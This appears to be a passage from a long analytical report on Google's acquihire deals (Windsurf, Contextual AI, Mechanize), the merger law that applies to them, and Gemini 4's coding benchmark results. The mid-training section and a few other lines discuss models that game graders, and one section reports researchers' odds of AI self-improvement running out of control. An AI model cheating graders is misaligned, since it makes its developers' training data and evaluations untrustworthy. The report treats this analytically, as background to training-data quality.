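About half of the $2.4 billion went to investors and half to the recruits as pay, as Temkin reported in *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid* (2025). A large part of the recruits' half was for the two founders. Greenoaks, an investment firm that owned 20% of Windsurf, received about $500 million on a $65 million investment. The $500 million is roughly a fifth of the $2.4 billion, so Greenoaks seems to have done about as well as it would have if Windsurf had sold for that price. The founders apparently took their share as pay from Google rather than as money for their stock.

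About 200 people stayed behind. Those who had joined within the past year received nothing from the Google deal, though they had expected a payout from the sale to OpenAI. Some of the people Google hired also lost their existing stock grants and had to start vesting again on a four-year schedule. Employees with vested shares would get something for them, according to a correction in Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*.

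The investors left more than $100 million in Windsurf. Several people told Temkin this was enough to pay every remaining employee at the share price implied by Google's deal. Doing so would have used up cash the company needed, and with its founders gone it was unlikely to raise more. One source thought Windsurf would probably have had to shut down after paying everyone, while another thought it could have stayed in business.

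Jeff Wang, who took over as chief executive, told Axios that people were crying. After a weekend of negotiations, he sold what remained to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition took the product, the intellectual property and all the staff Google hadn't hired, for a price that two of Temkin's sources estimated at $250 million. It also let employees' shares vest early and waived the first-year waiting period, according to VentureBeat, so every remaining employee gained something from the sale. Cognition then told staff to expect six-day, 80-hour weeks and offered nine months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave.

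Cognition's Devin had annualised revenue of $73 million in June 2025, just before Cognition bought Windsurf. By May 2026 the combined company's figure was $492 million, and Sacra's *Cognition* estimates that it reached $1 billion in September 2026. Investors valued the company at more than $26 billion in May 2026, up from $10 billion in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*. It is unclear how much of this growth came from Windsurf's customers and sales staff, and how much from the general boom in coding agents. Cognition renamed the Windsurf product Devin Desktop in 2026.

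Google's results are harder to judge. It got a coding platform, Antigravity, and Mohan to run it. But the deal was also meant to improve Gemini's coding, according to a letter by US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026). A year after Google spent $2.4 billion, Gemini was still behind its rivals at coding, though it might have been further behind without the Windsurf team. One possible reason is that Windsurf made a tool for programmers that ran largely on other companies' models, and that experience doesn't necessarily help with training a model.

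### Contextual AI and Hume AI

The deals of 2026 were much smaller. In May, Google DeepMind agreed to pay Contextual AI roughly $100 million, license its technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Google had made a similar deal with Hume AI, which develops voice technology, earlier in the year. It is too early to know whether the recruits from either company will stay or what they will add to Gemini.

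The Contextual deal cost less than $5 million per recruit, and the Windsurf deal about $60 million. The Windsurf average is misleading because the founders took much of the pay and half the total went to investors. Google was also making an offer to a company that had recently had a $3 billion buyer. These averages are therefore a poor measure of what one researcher is worth, as they depend heavily on what the investors could have got elsewhere.

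### US merger law

Two US laws matter for these deals. The Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another company's stock or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition, then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further. In 2026 the requirement applies to most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

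A licence-and-hire deal generally doesn't require notice because, as Cornerstone Research explains, the large company typically acquires neither voting shares nor assets. A company doesn't own its employees, so it can't sell them. A non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with the startup. An exclusive licence would be much closer to a sale, since the startup could no longer license the technology to anyone else.

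A federal rule that Warren and colleagues quote in their letter requires the agencies to disregard any device a company uses for the purpose of avoiding its duty to notify, and to judge the deal by its substance. An internal email proposing a licence to avoid a filing would be strong evidence of that purpose. But companies can usually give another reason for the structure, as Microsoft did when it said it had no use for a second chatbot.

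The Clayton Act applies whether or not a deal requires notice, so the government could also challenge one of these deals directly. A September 2026 article from the National Association of Attorneys General, the organisation of the states' chief legal officers, explains how the argument might go. Courts deciding merger cases have to predict future competition and can look beyond current sales. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court allowed the purchase of a coal producer because the producer's reserves were depleted or already committed, so its past output overstated its strength. A startup with hardly any sales could be the opposite case, because its team and technology might make it a serious rival. In the 2023 *Illumina* case, a federal appeals court accepted that companies can compete in research before most of them have a product to sell.

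The article fairly presents the arguments for such deals, which are that licensing can get a technology into use faster, engineers who change jobs spread ideas, and the startup might have failed anyway. But it concentrates on whether a deal would harm competition and says little about what is probably the weakest point in a US case. Before considering harm, a court would have to find that Google or Nvidia had acquired "any part of the assets" of a company that still owns all its technology.

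### Britain's ruling on Microsoft and Inflection

British law gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) more discretion on this point. A merger happens under the Enterprise Act 2002 when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so the buyer doesn't have to acquire a company. Under the CMA's guidance, a group of employees and their know-how can count as an enterprise if they allow a particular activity to continue.

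Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", which any company can find on the open market. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that nobody had known how many would accept its offers. It also said that Inflection still controlled its technology and could license it to anyone. Microsoft argued that Inflection's business had not continued inside Microsoft, because the recruits were working on Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot.

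The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment involving the ferry operator SeaFrance. Under this test, it concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and that the extra benefit existed because these people and assets had already worked together. Microsoft had obtained a complete team, with established projects, priorities and ways of working, that could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA also noted that AI technology goes out of date quickly without the people who develop it. It decided that hiring the core team would have counted as a merger even without the licence.

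Britain's rules also require the merging businesses to reach a certain size. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British web visits to chatbots, with Inflection adding at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Including ChatGPT presumably made the threshold much easier to reach.

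The CMA found that it could review the deal, then cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Its main distinction was emotional intelligence, but competitors didn't see that as much of a threat and could copy any feature that became popular. None of the potential business customers the CMA consulted had found Inflection's model more attractive than established alternatives.

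The decision offers limited guidance on Google's deals. Nearly all of Inflection's staff moved, whereas Google hired about a sixth of Windsurf's and another company bought the product. Under British law, acquiring part of a business can count as a merger, and Windsurf's research team might qualify as such a part, but it would have been harder than in Inflection's case to argue that its activities had moved to Google. British law also doesn't determine whether companies must notify regulators of a deal in the United States.

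### US investigations since 2025

American regulators had started looking at these deals in 2024, when the FTC examined Microsoft's agreement with Inflection and a similar one between Amazon and the startup Adept. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies, including Google's parent, and AI developers. The report mainly covered investment and cloud contracts, but the senators later cited its warning that such partnerships could lock in the dominance of large companies.

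In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. Google made the Windsurf deal less than two months later, so the investigation didn't deter it, either because its lawyers were confident or because the possible penalty was small compared with the benefit.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine these deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, as quoted by PYMNTS. He also raised the possibility of new guidance. In February, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any deals that broke the law. They named the Windsurf and Groq deals and Meta's investment in Scale AI. In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely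 to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has called them a "red flag". According to Torys, the European Commission is encouraging national authorities to refer such deals to it when they fall below its usual thresholds.

The most important case by the autumn of 2026 was Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to pay about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Groq, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Stanciuc (2026), citing the New York Times, reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Officials could seek fines but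 are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. They would have to show that it worked as a merger even though Nvidia had not formally taken control of Groq. Nvidia's spokesperson said the deal showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers, but Stanciuc notes that this doesn't explain why Nvidia chose this structure.

On 10 September 2026, the day before news broke that Google had completed its deal with Mechanize, American officials had made their suspicions of such deals clear, but a company considering one still had no US court ruling to go by. If fines are the worst likely outcome, a company that can pay $20 billion for a licence may treat them as part of the price.

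### How the arguments hold up

Google's deals partly support the complaint that this structure exists to avoid review. A $2.4 billion purchase of Windsurf would have been far above the reporting threshold, and the Justice Department was already investigating Google over Character.AI. Google could presumably have offered to buy the whole company, as OpenAI had been willing to do. But the FTC official's word "solely" is too strong. Google's payment to Contextual AI was below the $133.9 million threshold, so a purchase at that price would probably not have required notice. Buying the whole company might have cost more, which weakens the comparison a little, but the deal suggests that Google also likes this structure for ordinary business reasons, such as leaving behind products it doesn't want.

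These deals are quick, which defenders see as their main advantage. Google announced its Windsurf deal on the day Fortune reported the end of OpenAI's exclusivity, while SpaceX, which signed a deal to buy Cursor in June, did not expect to complete it until the third quarter. Speed matters to a lab that is months behind. But much of the time saved is time regulators would have used to examine the deal, and critics object mainly to that loss of scrutiny.

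The critics have a strong case on employees. Windsurf's remaining staff did reasonably well because Cognition bought the company within days and chose to treat them generously. Google's contract had not guaranteed this, and the $100 million left in the company would have been difficult to hand out without closing it. Staff can also fare badly in a purchase, and Cognition's led to buyouts and very long hours. But a buyer of the shares would normally have to pay everyone who owned them. In a licence-and-hire deal, the founders and investors decide how much to leave for the others.

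The record on competition is mixed. FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that a large company might hire talented people mainly to keep them from its rivals. Google doesn't seem to have done that. It put Shazeer in charge of Gemini and Mohan in charge of Antigravity, and it couldn't stop Shazeer from joining OpenAI. Windsurf's product also survived at a strong competitor. But when the research team left, Windsurf gave up much of its effort to develop its own models, which left one fewer company trying to build an alternative to the major labs' models. Wang presented this change as an advantage for Windsurf because it would save money and could switch to whichever lab's model was best.

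A non-exclusive licence leaves the technology available to others, and Cognition benefited from this when it bought Windsurf's technology. How long the technology stays useful depends on who is left to develop it. The CMA's point about AI technology going out of date applies here too. Stanciuc makes a similar point about Groq, which can still exist and license its chips without being able to compete as it did before. Windsurf had a popular product and a sales team that Cognition needed. A startup whose value was almost entirely in its researchers would have much less to offer the next customer.

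These deals can pay founders and investors well. Windsurf's investors made about four times what they had put in, though most had hoped for more. Inflection's investors did less well. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million in its deal with the company, which had raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier. Founders who do well while their staff do not may also lose investors' support later. The investor Vinod Khosla called Windsurf a really bad example of founders leaving their teams behind, and wrote that he would "definitely" not work with its founders next time.

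## August 2026: the reported talks and what $1.5 billion would pay for

### Business Insider's report

Almost everything outsiders knew in August about the price and terms of the Mechanize deal came from one Business Insider article. Its four sources, who were familiar with the talks, put the hiring and the licence together at more than $1.5 billion, though some of them warned that details could still change. The talks had been going on for some weeks, according to 金融界. Google and Mechanize declined to comment.

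One source described the licence as non-exclusive and said the recruits would work on evaluating and developing models, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the article. 金融界 attributes only the recruits' planned work to one person, while SiliconANGLE attributes the terms loosely to "the sources". One anonymous person is weak evidence for the important claim that the licence is non-exclusive, but the claim is plausible because Google had taken such licences from Character.AI and Windsurf.

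智东西 reported that, as of 6 August, it was undecided which employees would join Google and what technology the licence would cover. The August accounts also don't include the number of recruits or how the parties would divide the money. It is not known who the four people were. Someone on Mechanize's side could have benefited from the publication of a high figure, since it might have attracted another bidder. The four people are unlikely to have each invented the same number, but they may all have heard it from the same source.

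Later articles add little confirmation, because SiliconANGLE, PYMNTS and The Next Web all relayed Business Insider's report without sources of their own. 金融界's AI-generated item attributes the four people's account to the Chinese outlet Sina Finance, so a reader could easily mistake it for independent reporting. On 25 August, Gonzales wrote in eWeek that the talks had been "advanced", a word these earlier articles don't use. The word may come from Business Insider's original article, but Gonzales offers no new reporting to support it.

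### How a hiring deal became an acquisition

Much of the coverage described the talks as a purchase. On X, the investor Deedy Das called them an acquisition. The Next Web explained that Google would get something "narrower than an acquisition", but a short summary of that article on the financial site AllMind said Google was in talks "to acquire Mechanize". 智东西's headline more accurately described Google as poaching a team, but it presented more than 10 billion yuan as money already being spent.

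Dotan and Newcomer (2025) used the same shorthand a year earlier in *Windsurf’s Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A*. Under the headline, they referred to Alphabet's "$2.4 billion acquisition of the coding app maker", but their opening paragraph correctly describes a deal for the founders, some engineers and a licence.

The $1.5 billion probably covered pay for the recruits as well as the licence, although SiliconANGLE treats it as the price of the licence, with the hiring as an extra. The Next Web, following the news site RuntimeWire, warned that the figure was the value of the whole arrangement and might include licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors. The Windsurf deal was reported in a similar way. PYMNTS and Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted* describe the whole $2.4 billion as licensing fees, but according to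 The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, the sum also covered several years' pay for the recruits. Sacra's *Codeium*, a profile of Windsurf under its former name, puts that pay at about half of the total.

### What the arithmetic shows

Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in April, in a round that raised $9.1 million. The reported $1.5 billion was three times that valuation, about 165 times the amount raised, and about $43 million for each of the company's roughly 35 employees.

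The $1.5 billion package includes future pay, while the valuation covers only the company's shares. If Google and Mechanize had divided the money as in the Windsurf deal, with half going to the recruits as pay, shareholders would have received $750 million, or one and a half times the April valuation. They would probably have kept their shares too. Windsurf's investors were paid through the licence fee and kept their stakes, sources told Reuters in a story carried by Business Reporter. Shares in what remained of Mechanize would have had some value in addition to the payment.

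The $9.1 million had bought less than 2% of the company, so the figure of 165 is not the investors' return. If Mechanize had paid out $750 million in proportion to shareholdings, the April investors would have received about $13.7 million, a gain of roughly 50% in under four months. The company's first backers had invested a year earlier, so $9.1 million is presumably not all the money it raised.

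The $43 million per employee is not what each employee would be paid, because it counts people Google did not plan to hire and includes money for shareholders. A figure per recruit would be more useful, but the August reports gave no number of recruits. It would be $150 million each for 10 recruits, or $50 million each for 30. The Windsurf deal came to about $60 million per recruit, so Google would have had to hire at least 25 of Mechanize's 35 employees to pay no more than that per recruit.

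Sacra's profile of Windsurf has enough detail for a fuller comparison.

| | Mechanize, as reported in August 2026 | Windsurf, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package | More than $1.5 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| Last valuation | $500 million | $1.25 billion |
| Package divided by valuation | 3 | 1.9 |
| Known funding | $9.1 million | About $243 million |
| Package divided by known funding | 165 | 10 |
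| Staff before the deal | About 35 | About 250 |
| Package per member of staff | $43 million | $9.6 million |
| Recruits | Not reported | About 40 |
| Annualised revenue | Not published | $82 million |

By these ratios Mechanize was much more expensive than Windsurf, even though Windsurf had a popular product. But Windsurf's valuation was nearly a year old. It had since discussed raising money at a valuation of $2.85 billion and agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. Google paid less than either figure, to a company whose sale had just collapsed. Mechanize's valuation was recent, and no report suggests it was under similar pressure. OpenAI's offer also provided a clear reference point for Windsurf's price, while no report names a rival bidder for Mechanize.

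The Mechanize price looks even higher next to Google's May deal with Contextual AI, which worked out to less than $5 million per recruit. At that rate, Google could have hired all 35 people for under $175 million. Even the high going rate for AI researchers therefore doesn't explain most of the reported price.

Google could afford the deal. The Next Web cites an estimate from the technology site Wccftech that Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year to use Gemini. At that rate, eighteen months of payments would cover the Mechanize deal. The risk is therefore tolerable for Google, but that doesn't mean the deal would be worth the price.

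### The stock of finished tasks

Mechanize's existing tasks can account for only a small part of the price. The company was less than 16 months old and had presumably started with fewer staff, so 2,000 finished tasks would be a generous guess. At $20,000 each, which labs rarely paid, they would be worth $40 million. Many of the older ones would also have lost value as models learned to solve them.

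As an ordinary customer, Google could have bought 75,000 tasks at that price for $1.5 billion. With 30 people each finishing about one a week, Mechanize would have needed about 50 years to make them.

The licence might have covered more than tasks. Mechanize must have software for building and checking environments, and its engineers keep written explanations of why leading models fail. That material could help Google write its own tasks and would stay useful for longer than the tasks Mechanize has already written. A licence would also give the recruits the legal protection that Microsoft wanted in the Inflection deal. These benefits are plausible but hard to price without knowing what the licence would include. Since rivals could take the same licence, none of these benefits would give Google a lasting advantage.

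### The skill of making new ones

Mechanize's staff are a better explanation for the price. The Next Web argues that Google would be paying for their judgement in finding where the best coding models fail and building fair tests around those failures. A licence would give Google the finished work, and hiring the staff would let it produce new work as models improved. This explanation fits the plan to assign the recruits to evaluation and development. It also fits Google's disappointing attempt in June to improve Gemini's coding with new data, if the problem was that Google's staff had chosen the wrong data.

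There is also a good reason to employ such people instead of buying from them. An outside supplier often doesn't know how a lab uses its tasks and can't watch the training, so it might learn weeks later, or never, that a model had begun to exploit a grader. An employee could notice the problem, fix the grader the same day and check whether the next version of the model behaved better. A lab also has good reason not to show its unreleased models' weaknesses to a company that works for Anthropic too.

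The most serious objection to the price is probably that Google could get most of this by building tasks itself. At a week per task, 40 engineers could build 2,000 tasks in about a year. Even at Mechanize's advertised salary of $500,000, their labour would cost $20 million. Google employs many capable programmers and was already working on coding without Mechanize. Gonzales points out that it had presented new agentic coding tools at its May conference, and in August it released Gemini 3.7 Flash with coding as a main selling point.

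The skill is also evidently teachable to some extent, since Mechanize hires engineers and shows them how to make their tasks harder. Google could presumably do the same with a few experienced people in charge. It might have lacked those people, but then the value of the deal lies in perhaps five or ten of Mechanize's 35 people, and the price for each of them is extraordinary.

Nobody outside the labs can say how good those people are. The main public evidence is GBA Eval, which gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, according to 智东西. The benchmark shows that Mechanize can design a clever grader and that Google's models did badly on one long task, but not that training on Mechanize's tasks produces a better programmer than training on a competitor's. Anthropic was a customer and has excellent coding models, but it bought from many suppliers and had its own researchers.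 Google may have had better evidence, for instance from trying some of Mechanize's tasks in its own training runs, which would make the price much easier to defend.

### Months saved

Google was late, and an existing team could start sooner than one it had to assemble. Even a short delay was expensive, because at its August rate Claude Code brought in $1.5 billion in a little over five weeks.

That comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because Google would not have gained Claude Code's revenue by hiring Mechanize's staff. A more cautious assumption might be that a competitive coding agent would bring Google an extra $5 billion a year in revenue, with 40% left after the cost of running the models. The profit would be $2 billion a year, and the deal would pay for itself if it brought that profit forward by nine months. Both figures are guesses, and the margin is especially uncertain.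 Sacra describes Windsurf's margin as "very negative", since it spent more on running models than it charged its users. Google runs its own models on its own chips, so its costs should be lower, but it would also have to compete on price.

Better coding might benefit Google beyond these sales. Google's own engineers use Claude Code, according to the Apple news site iClarified (2026). Apple chose Gemini to help power Siri but built Anthropic's models into Xcode, its tool for writing apps. Apple may have had other reasons, so this is weak evidence that Google lost business because of Gemini's coding ability. But it suggests that a customer can use Gemini for one purpose and another company's models for programming.

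Gemini had still not caught up with its rivals a year after the Windsurf deal, which is a reason to doubt that spending more money will help Google catch up faster. The Next Web considers the Mechanize deal different because Windsurf gave Google a product for developers, while Mechanize would help it train the underlying model. But Windsurf's product went to Cognition, and Windsurf had been developing its own coding models, SWE-1 and two smaller versions. The people Google hired in 2025 were therefore closer to model training than this contrast implies, though, unlike Mechanize's staff, they never worked mainly on writing training tasks.

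New staff would also need time to learn Google's systems, and Google would then have to train a model on their tasks, test it and take it through the approvals that had already slowed Gemini 3.5 Pro. If Google mostly needed good tasks quickly, ordering them from Mechanize and several competitors would have been faster than negotiating for weeks over staff and a licence. Hiring makes more sense as an investment in Google's 2027 models.

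### Keeping the team from rivals

Google might also have wanted to stop another company from hiring the team. Anthropic was already a customer and knew the team's work, and Google had been losing researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI all year. No August report gives this as a motive, and Google would have found it awkward to admit while American officials were examining such deals.

The licence is non-exclusive, so Google would be paying more than $1.5 billion for technology that Anthropic and OpenAI could also license. Google could still get most of the benefit of exclusivity if the people who made the tasks moved there, because competitors would only have access to a collection that lost value with every new model.

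That would hurt competitors less if they could easily replace Mechanize, and they had dozens of other suppliers. Google planned to hire only some of the staff, so a rival could approach the others. Google had also invested in Anthropic, as iClarified notes, so holding Anthropic back would slightly reduce the value of Google's stake.

If Google had mainly wanted to shut out rivals, an exclusive licence would have been the direct way to do it, though it would presumably have cost more and looked more like a purchase to merger authorities.

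## September to December 2026: the completed deal and its effects

### Who went to Google

Google closed the deal within about five weeks of the first news of the talks. On 11 September Business Insider reported that Besiroglu and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and that Guive Assadi was now chief executive of Mechanize. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile confirms his move, but IT之家's summary of the article cites only unspecified reports for the engineers' moves.

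Erdil also moved, as Patel (2026) introduced him as a researcher at Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode of 27 November. Patel was one of Mechanize's first investors and knows the founders well, so this is unlikely to be a mistake. IT之家 wrote that Mechanize had lost its founding team, which implies that Barnett left as well, but it did not name him or report where he went.

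The price is still undisclosed. IT之家 reports that the financial terms are now public, but the only figure it gives is the $1.5 billion discussed earlier, so this may be a mistranslation of a statement that they are not. For 13 people, $1.5 billion would come to about $115 million each, nearly twice the average in the Windsurf deal, so Google may have paid less than the reported figure or hired more people than the first reports counted.

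IT之家 also says that this kind of deal spares a company the review that the FTC or Britain's CMA would give a formal merger. That is not always true in Britain, where the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger. The leaders and perhaps a third of the staff left Mechanize together, a larger share than Google took from Windsurf but a much smaller one than Microsoft took from Inflection.

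### Mid-training and the Polaris team

The Next Web said in August that the recruits would help evaluate and develop models. By September most of them were reportedly working on mid-training, the stage in which a model imitates carefully chosen material. Their experience writing tasks and graders could be useful there, because a lab can use a grader to choose the material.

Suppose Google has 1,000 hard programming tasks and runs an existing model 64 times on each. If the model honestly solves the task in 2% of attempts, Google gets 1,280 good records for the next model to imitate. If the model also tricks the grader in 1% of attempts, Google collects another 640 records, and a third of the collection would teach the next model to cheat. Better graders would keep those records out.

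Good mid-training also makes the later RL less wasteful. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, only about 6% of groups of 64 attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If imitation first raises its success rate to 2%, about 73% of the groups will contain a success.

In October Besiroglu also advertised jobs on Polaris, a new DeepMind team that designs evaluations for coding agents, according to *'No Degree Needed'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Google promised engineers freedom to prototype and publish research, possibly in response to complaints inside DeepMind about slow publication. Besiroglu put total pay at $550,000 to $1.1 million and told applicants to ignore the figure in the official advertisement, which left out shares. He said no degree was necessary. One critic replied that the preferred qualifications included experience of elite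 mathematics and programming contests, which favours people who already know about them.

It is unclear whether Besiroglu leads Polaris or how many of his former colleagues work there. But the team's purpose is very close to Mechanize's old business, and the advertisement suggests that Google wanted the Mechanize recruits to be the start of a larger group. The advertisement also bears on whether Google needed the deal. If Google can find suitable engineers for at most $1.1 million a year, the premium it paid for Mechanize's people makes sense only if those recruits can teach the other engineers something, or if the time saved was very valuable.

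A dozen arrivals barely change the size of a lab that employs thousands. Fortune (2026) argued in August that experience matters more than headcount, since relatively few people know how to train and improve a frontier model and their work can determine how fast a lab progresses. This is a better argument for keeping someone like Shazeer than for hiring the Mechanize group. Mechanize sold tasks to labs and did not train models itself, so its former staff presumably had to learn much about model training after they joined Google.

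### The recruits' new employer and the safety argument

The move also changes the founders' position in their 2025 argument with AI safety researchers. Barnett had defended automating software engineering partly because he thought a software singularity was unlikely. But Google co-founder Sergey Brin wants something close to one. The Decoder reported that, before the Mechanize talks became public, he told employees that stronger coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself. A capable coding agent, combined with AI that can do mathematics and run experiments, might eventually do much of AI researchers' work.

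On Patel's podcast, Erdil put the chance of this running out of control in the next three years at 10–20%. In that case, a lab would make perhaps ten years of progress in six months without more computing power or real-world data. He thought the evidence was too weak to expect this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, put the chance above 50%. He also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

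Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, at the early end of the range that he and Besiroglu had given in 2025 for an AI able to replace any remote worker. His timeline has therefore remained long despite a year and a half of fast progress in coding, although the two forecasts don't describe quite the same thing. But a 10–20% chance is not negligible for an outcome that Mechanize's critics consider catastrophic. Erdil seems to accept some of this. Patel had expected a debate, but the two guests agreed more than he expected, including that the possibility was serious enough to need a proper plan. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause.

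### Mechanize without its founders

Roughly 20 people would have remained at Mechanize if all three founders and about a dozen engineers left. 智东西 reported that, under the terms discussed in August, the company would continue and keep ownership of its technology. If the final contract included those terms, Assadi's company still owns its finished tasks and the software for making more, and can license both to anyone.

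Mechanize probably has enough money for now. At the $500,000 salary it advertised in 2025, 20 people would cost $10 million a year. The $9.1 million it raised in April would cover about eleven months of that if none of it had been spent. The company may also have kept part of Google's licence fee, just as Windsurf's investors left some money behind for the people Google didn't hire.

Replacing the people who left will be harder. New engineers have to learn where the best models fail and how to write graders those models can't game, and many of the people who could teach them have left. Polaris is now looking for the same kind of engineer and offering up to twice Mechanize's advertised salary. Mechanize can also offer shares, but applicants may reasonably wonder what they are worth now that the founders have left.

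The finished tasks may keep their value longer for developers with weaker models. Claude can learn little more from a task it now solves nine times out of ten, but a weaker model might solve the same task one time in thirty and learn a lot from it. Mechanize could therefore sell its older work to developers some months behind the leaders. They would probably pay less than Anthropic, and Mechanize would be competing with free environments as well as other suppliers.

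It could also leave coding to Google and return to its original plan. In its founding announcement, Mechanize promised to simulate jobs in which success has no clear definition and workers must coordinate. Fewer suppliers have solved that problem, but Mechanize had not solved it either, and it would be starting again with a smaller, less experienced team.

### Scale AI as a precedent

Customers have previously left a supplier of training data over its ties to a competitor. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which sold labs data written and labelled by people, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to stop buying from it. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year; Scale's total revenue in 2024 was about $870 million. Reuters' sources said Microsoft and xAI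 were also pulling back. In July Scale laid off about 200 people, 14% of its staff.

The labs feared that Meta would find out what they were working on. A lab ordering training data has to tell the supplier what its model does badly, and may have to show it an unreleased product. Google's reaction in 2025 therefore gives some idea of how Anthropic or OpenAI might regard Mechanize now.

Scale's trouble had other causes besides this fear. OpenAI had begun to reduce its work with Scale months before Meta's investment, and Scale's new management said the company had expanded too quickly. The quality of Scale's data may have mattered too. That August, TechCrunch reported that some researchers at Meta preferred data from Scale's competitors, even though Meta owned nearly half of Scale.

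Ownership is the clearest difference between the two cases. Meta became Scale's largest outside shareholder and Wang stayed on its board, so customers could expect the connection to last. The reported terms gave Google no stake in Mechanize, but if Besiroglu and Erdil kept their shares, a lab that buys from Mechanize today would still be paying a company partly owned by two Google employees.

Much of the possible damage to Anthropic had also already happened by September. Some of the people who moved to Google presumably knew which tasks Anthropic had bought and where its models had failed. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from passing on details, but they can't forget which kinds of task were useful. Cancelling future orders would keep Anthropic's newer plans from people still in touch with former colleagues, but it would not recover the knowledge that had already moved to Google.

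Anthropic has been strict about a competitor's involvement before. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. It restored access after Cognition bought the company. But Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so Anthropic already accepts considerable dependence on this rival.

The loss of skill may hurt Mechanize more than the loss of trust. Scale kept most of its employees and its large network of contractors after Wang left, and could still deliver the same work. Mechanize, by contrast, lost the people who had made its tasks worth a high price. Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen suppliers and could move its orders for either reason without announcing it. Scale's experience suggests that it could do so within weeks.

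### Gemini 4's coding results

By mid-October Google had a large new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on the market. Cross (2026), in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*, reports that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of programming by autonomous agents. It still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by several points on Artificial Analysis's overall score, which covers much more than coding.

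The result was weaker on a harder test, FrontierCode, a benchmark published by Cognition, which had bought what was left of Windsurf. Maintainers of open-source projects write the marking criteria, which are meant to measure whether they would accept a model's code into their project. The benchmark therefore partly grades code quality, which ordinary tests miss. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero.

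Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the tasks larger and the standards stricter. The reference solutions changed 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, in projects that were 25% larger on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
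| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |

Argon was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version and 19 points behind on the new one. Google's models had shown the same pattern in the spring, when they nearly matched OpenAI's at short bug fixes but did very badly at writing an emulator. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Cognition's own SWE-2 also fell about as steeply as Argon on the new version, and only the Anthropic and OpenAI models held up well. Cognition competes with Google's Antigravity, but it is unlikely to have rigged the test in its own favour, because its own model scored below Google's.

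Part of the drop may be because labs had had time to prepare for the kinds of task in version 1.1, while version 2.0 was new. The rule about essential criteria also magnifies small differences, since a nearly acceptable solution scores the same as a useless one. The benchmark is good evidence that Argon finished fewer large jobs to a maintainer's standard than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

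### Whether the recruits made the difference

The recruits from Mechanize can have had little or no influence on Gemini 4's pretraining. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 August that Google claimed to have already started training the model. Besiroglu joined DeepMind at some point that month, and Argon was out by mid-October.

Going by the dates, the recruits could have contributed to the later stages of Argon's training, mid-training and RL. They would have had about two months before Argon appeared, less the time Google needed for testing and approval.

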